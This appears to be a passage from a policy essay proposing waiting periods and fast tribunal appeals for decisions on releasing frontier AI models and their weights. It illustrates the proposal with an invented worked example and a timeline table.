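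European procurement law has a tested way to stop an irreversible step from defeating an appeal. After choosing a winner, a public body must usually wait at least ten days before signing the contract. If a losing bidder challenges the decision in that time, the body cannot sign until the reviewer has ruled on either the challenge or a request for interim measures. A challenger can use this process to delay a competitor, so a similar rule for model weights would need a short deadline for the ruling and a quick way to dismiss weak cases.

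### A worked example in both directions

The model, dates and rules in this example are invented. An evaluator sends a signed report to the commerce secretary and a congressional committee on 22 February 2027. The secretary decides on Monday 1 March, which is day 0. The developer wants to sell online access to the model and publish its weights.

Under the rules, the developer must wait ten days after approval before publishing weights. An appeal extends the wait until a tribunal rules, which it must do within 14 days. The tribunal can suspend or restore online access within five days of an appeal.

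In one version, the evaluator advises delaying a model's release by eight weeks. The model broke into copies of hospital networks in 12 of 40 attempts, using flaws that software makers could fix by late April. The secretary permits immediate release. He thinks hospitals will find the flaws sooner if they have the model, and secret intelligence suggests that a foreign company is about to publish a similar one.

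In the other version, the evaluator finds no reason to delay because its staff could not get past the safeguards in 300 hours of testing. The secretary blocks the model anyway after another company privately shows officials a jailbreak.

| | Advice to delay, but the secretary permits | No bar found, but the secretary blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded on day 0 (1 March) | The findings he accepts, the benefit to hospitals and, in a classified annex, the intelligence | The finding he disputes, what the jailbreak made possible, whether officials tried it on other models and what would end the block |
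| Published by day 3 (4 March) | The advice, his public reasons and a general description of the annex | The order, the evaluator's contrary view and the type of danger, without the technique |
| Who is heard | The evaluator, developer, hospitals and public advocate, with a cleared lawyer to challenge the annex | The developer and its cleared engineers, the evaluator and, in writing, customers |
| Who can appeal by day 10 (11 March) | The public advocate | The developer or a customer that lost access |
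| What the tribunal can order by day 24 (25 March) | Suspend online access, stop publication of the weights, or send the decision back | Restore or limit online access, or send the decision back |

When the secretary permits the release, the advocate's best argument is against releasing the weights. Hospitals can use the model online, so the benefit to them does not justify letting anyone download it. The foreign company's plans might, but the cleared lawyer could ask how reliable the intelligence is and how similar the other model would be. If the answers are poor, the tribunal should leave the online service running and send back only the decision on the weights.

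Suppose the tribunal gives the secretary 14 days to decide again. The weights would remain unpublished until 8 April, more than five weeks into the eight-week delay that the evaluator wanted. The advocate would have won much of the delay just by bringing a plausible case, which is a real drawback if the secretary was right. Without the waiting period, though, the developer could have published on 1 March. By 25 March the tribunal could have done little more than order the developer to take down its own copy.

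When the secretary blocks the model, the evaluator can help most by trying the jailbreak on this model and its rivals, so the order must let evaluators keep using the model. The Fable 5 directive did not protect that work because, as Chatham House observed, its limits on foreign access also restricted other countries' AI safety institutes. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the administration's framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

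If the rivals' models do the same thing, the tribunal could restore online access on 25 March, 24 days after the block. The developer would then have waited longer than Anthropic did in its negotiations. The five-day ruling is important because a developer that appealed on 2 March could be back online by 7 March, at least for known customers. The tribunal should be slower to allow publication of the weights, because if new evidence appeared it could cut off the online service again but could not recall published weights.

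The FRONTIER Act would take longer if everyone used all the time it allows. The developer would apply for a hearing on 11 March and receive a decision by 10 April. The secretary would have until the provisional order expired on 15 April to issue a final order, and a court could review the evidence only after that final order. New models stay at the top for a median of seven weeks, which in this case would end on 19 April, probably before the court had set a schedule. If the secretary permitted the release instead, nobody could get a hearing under the Act, because there would be no order to challenge.
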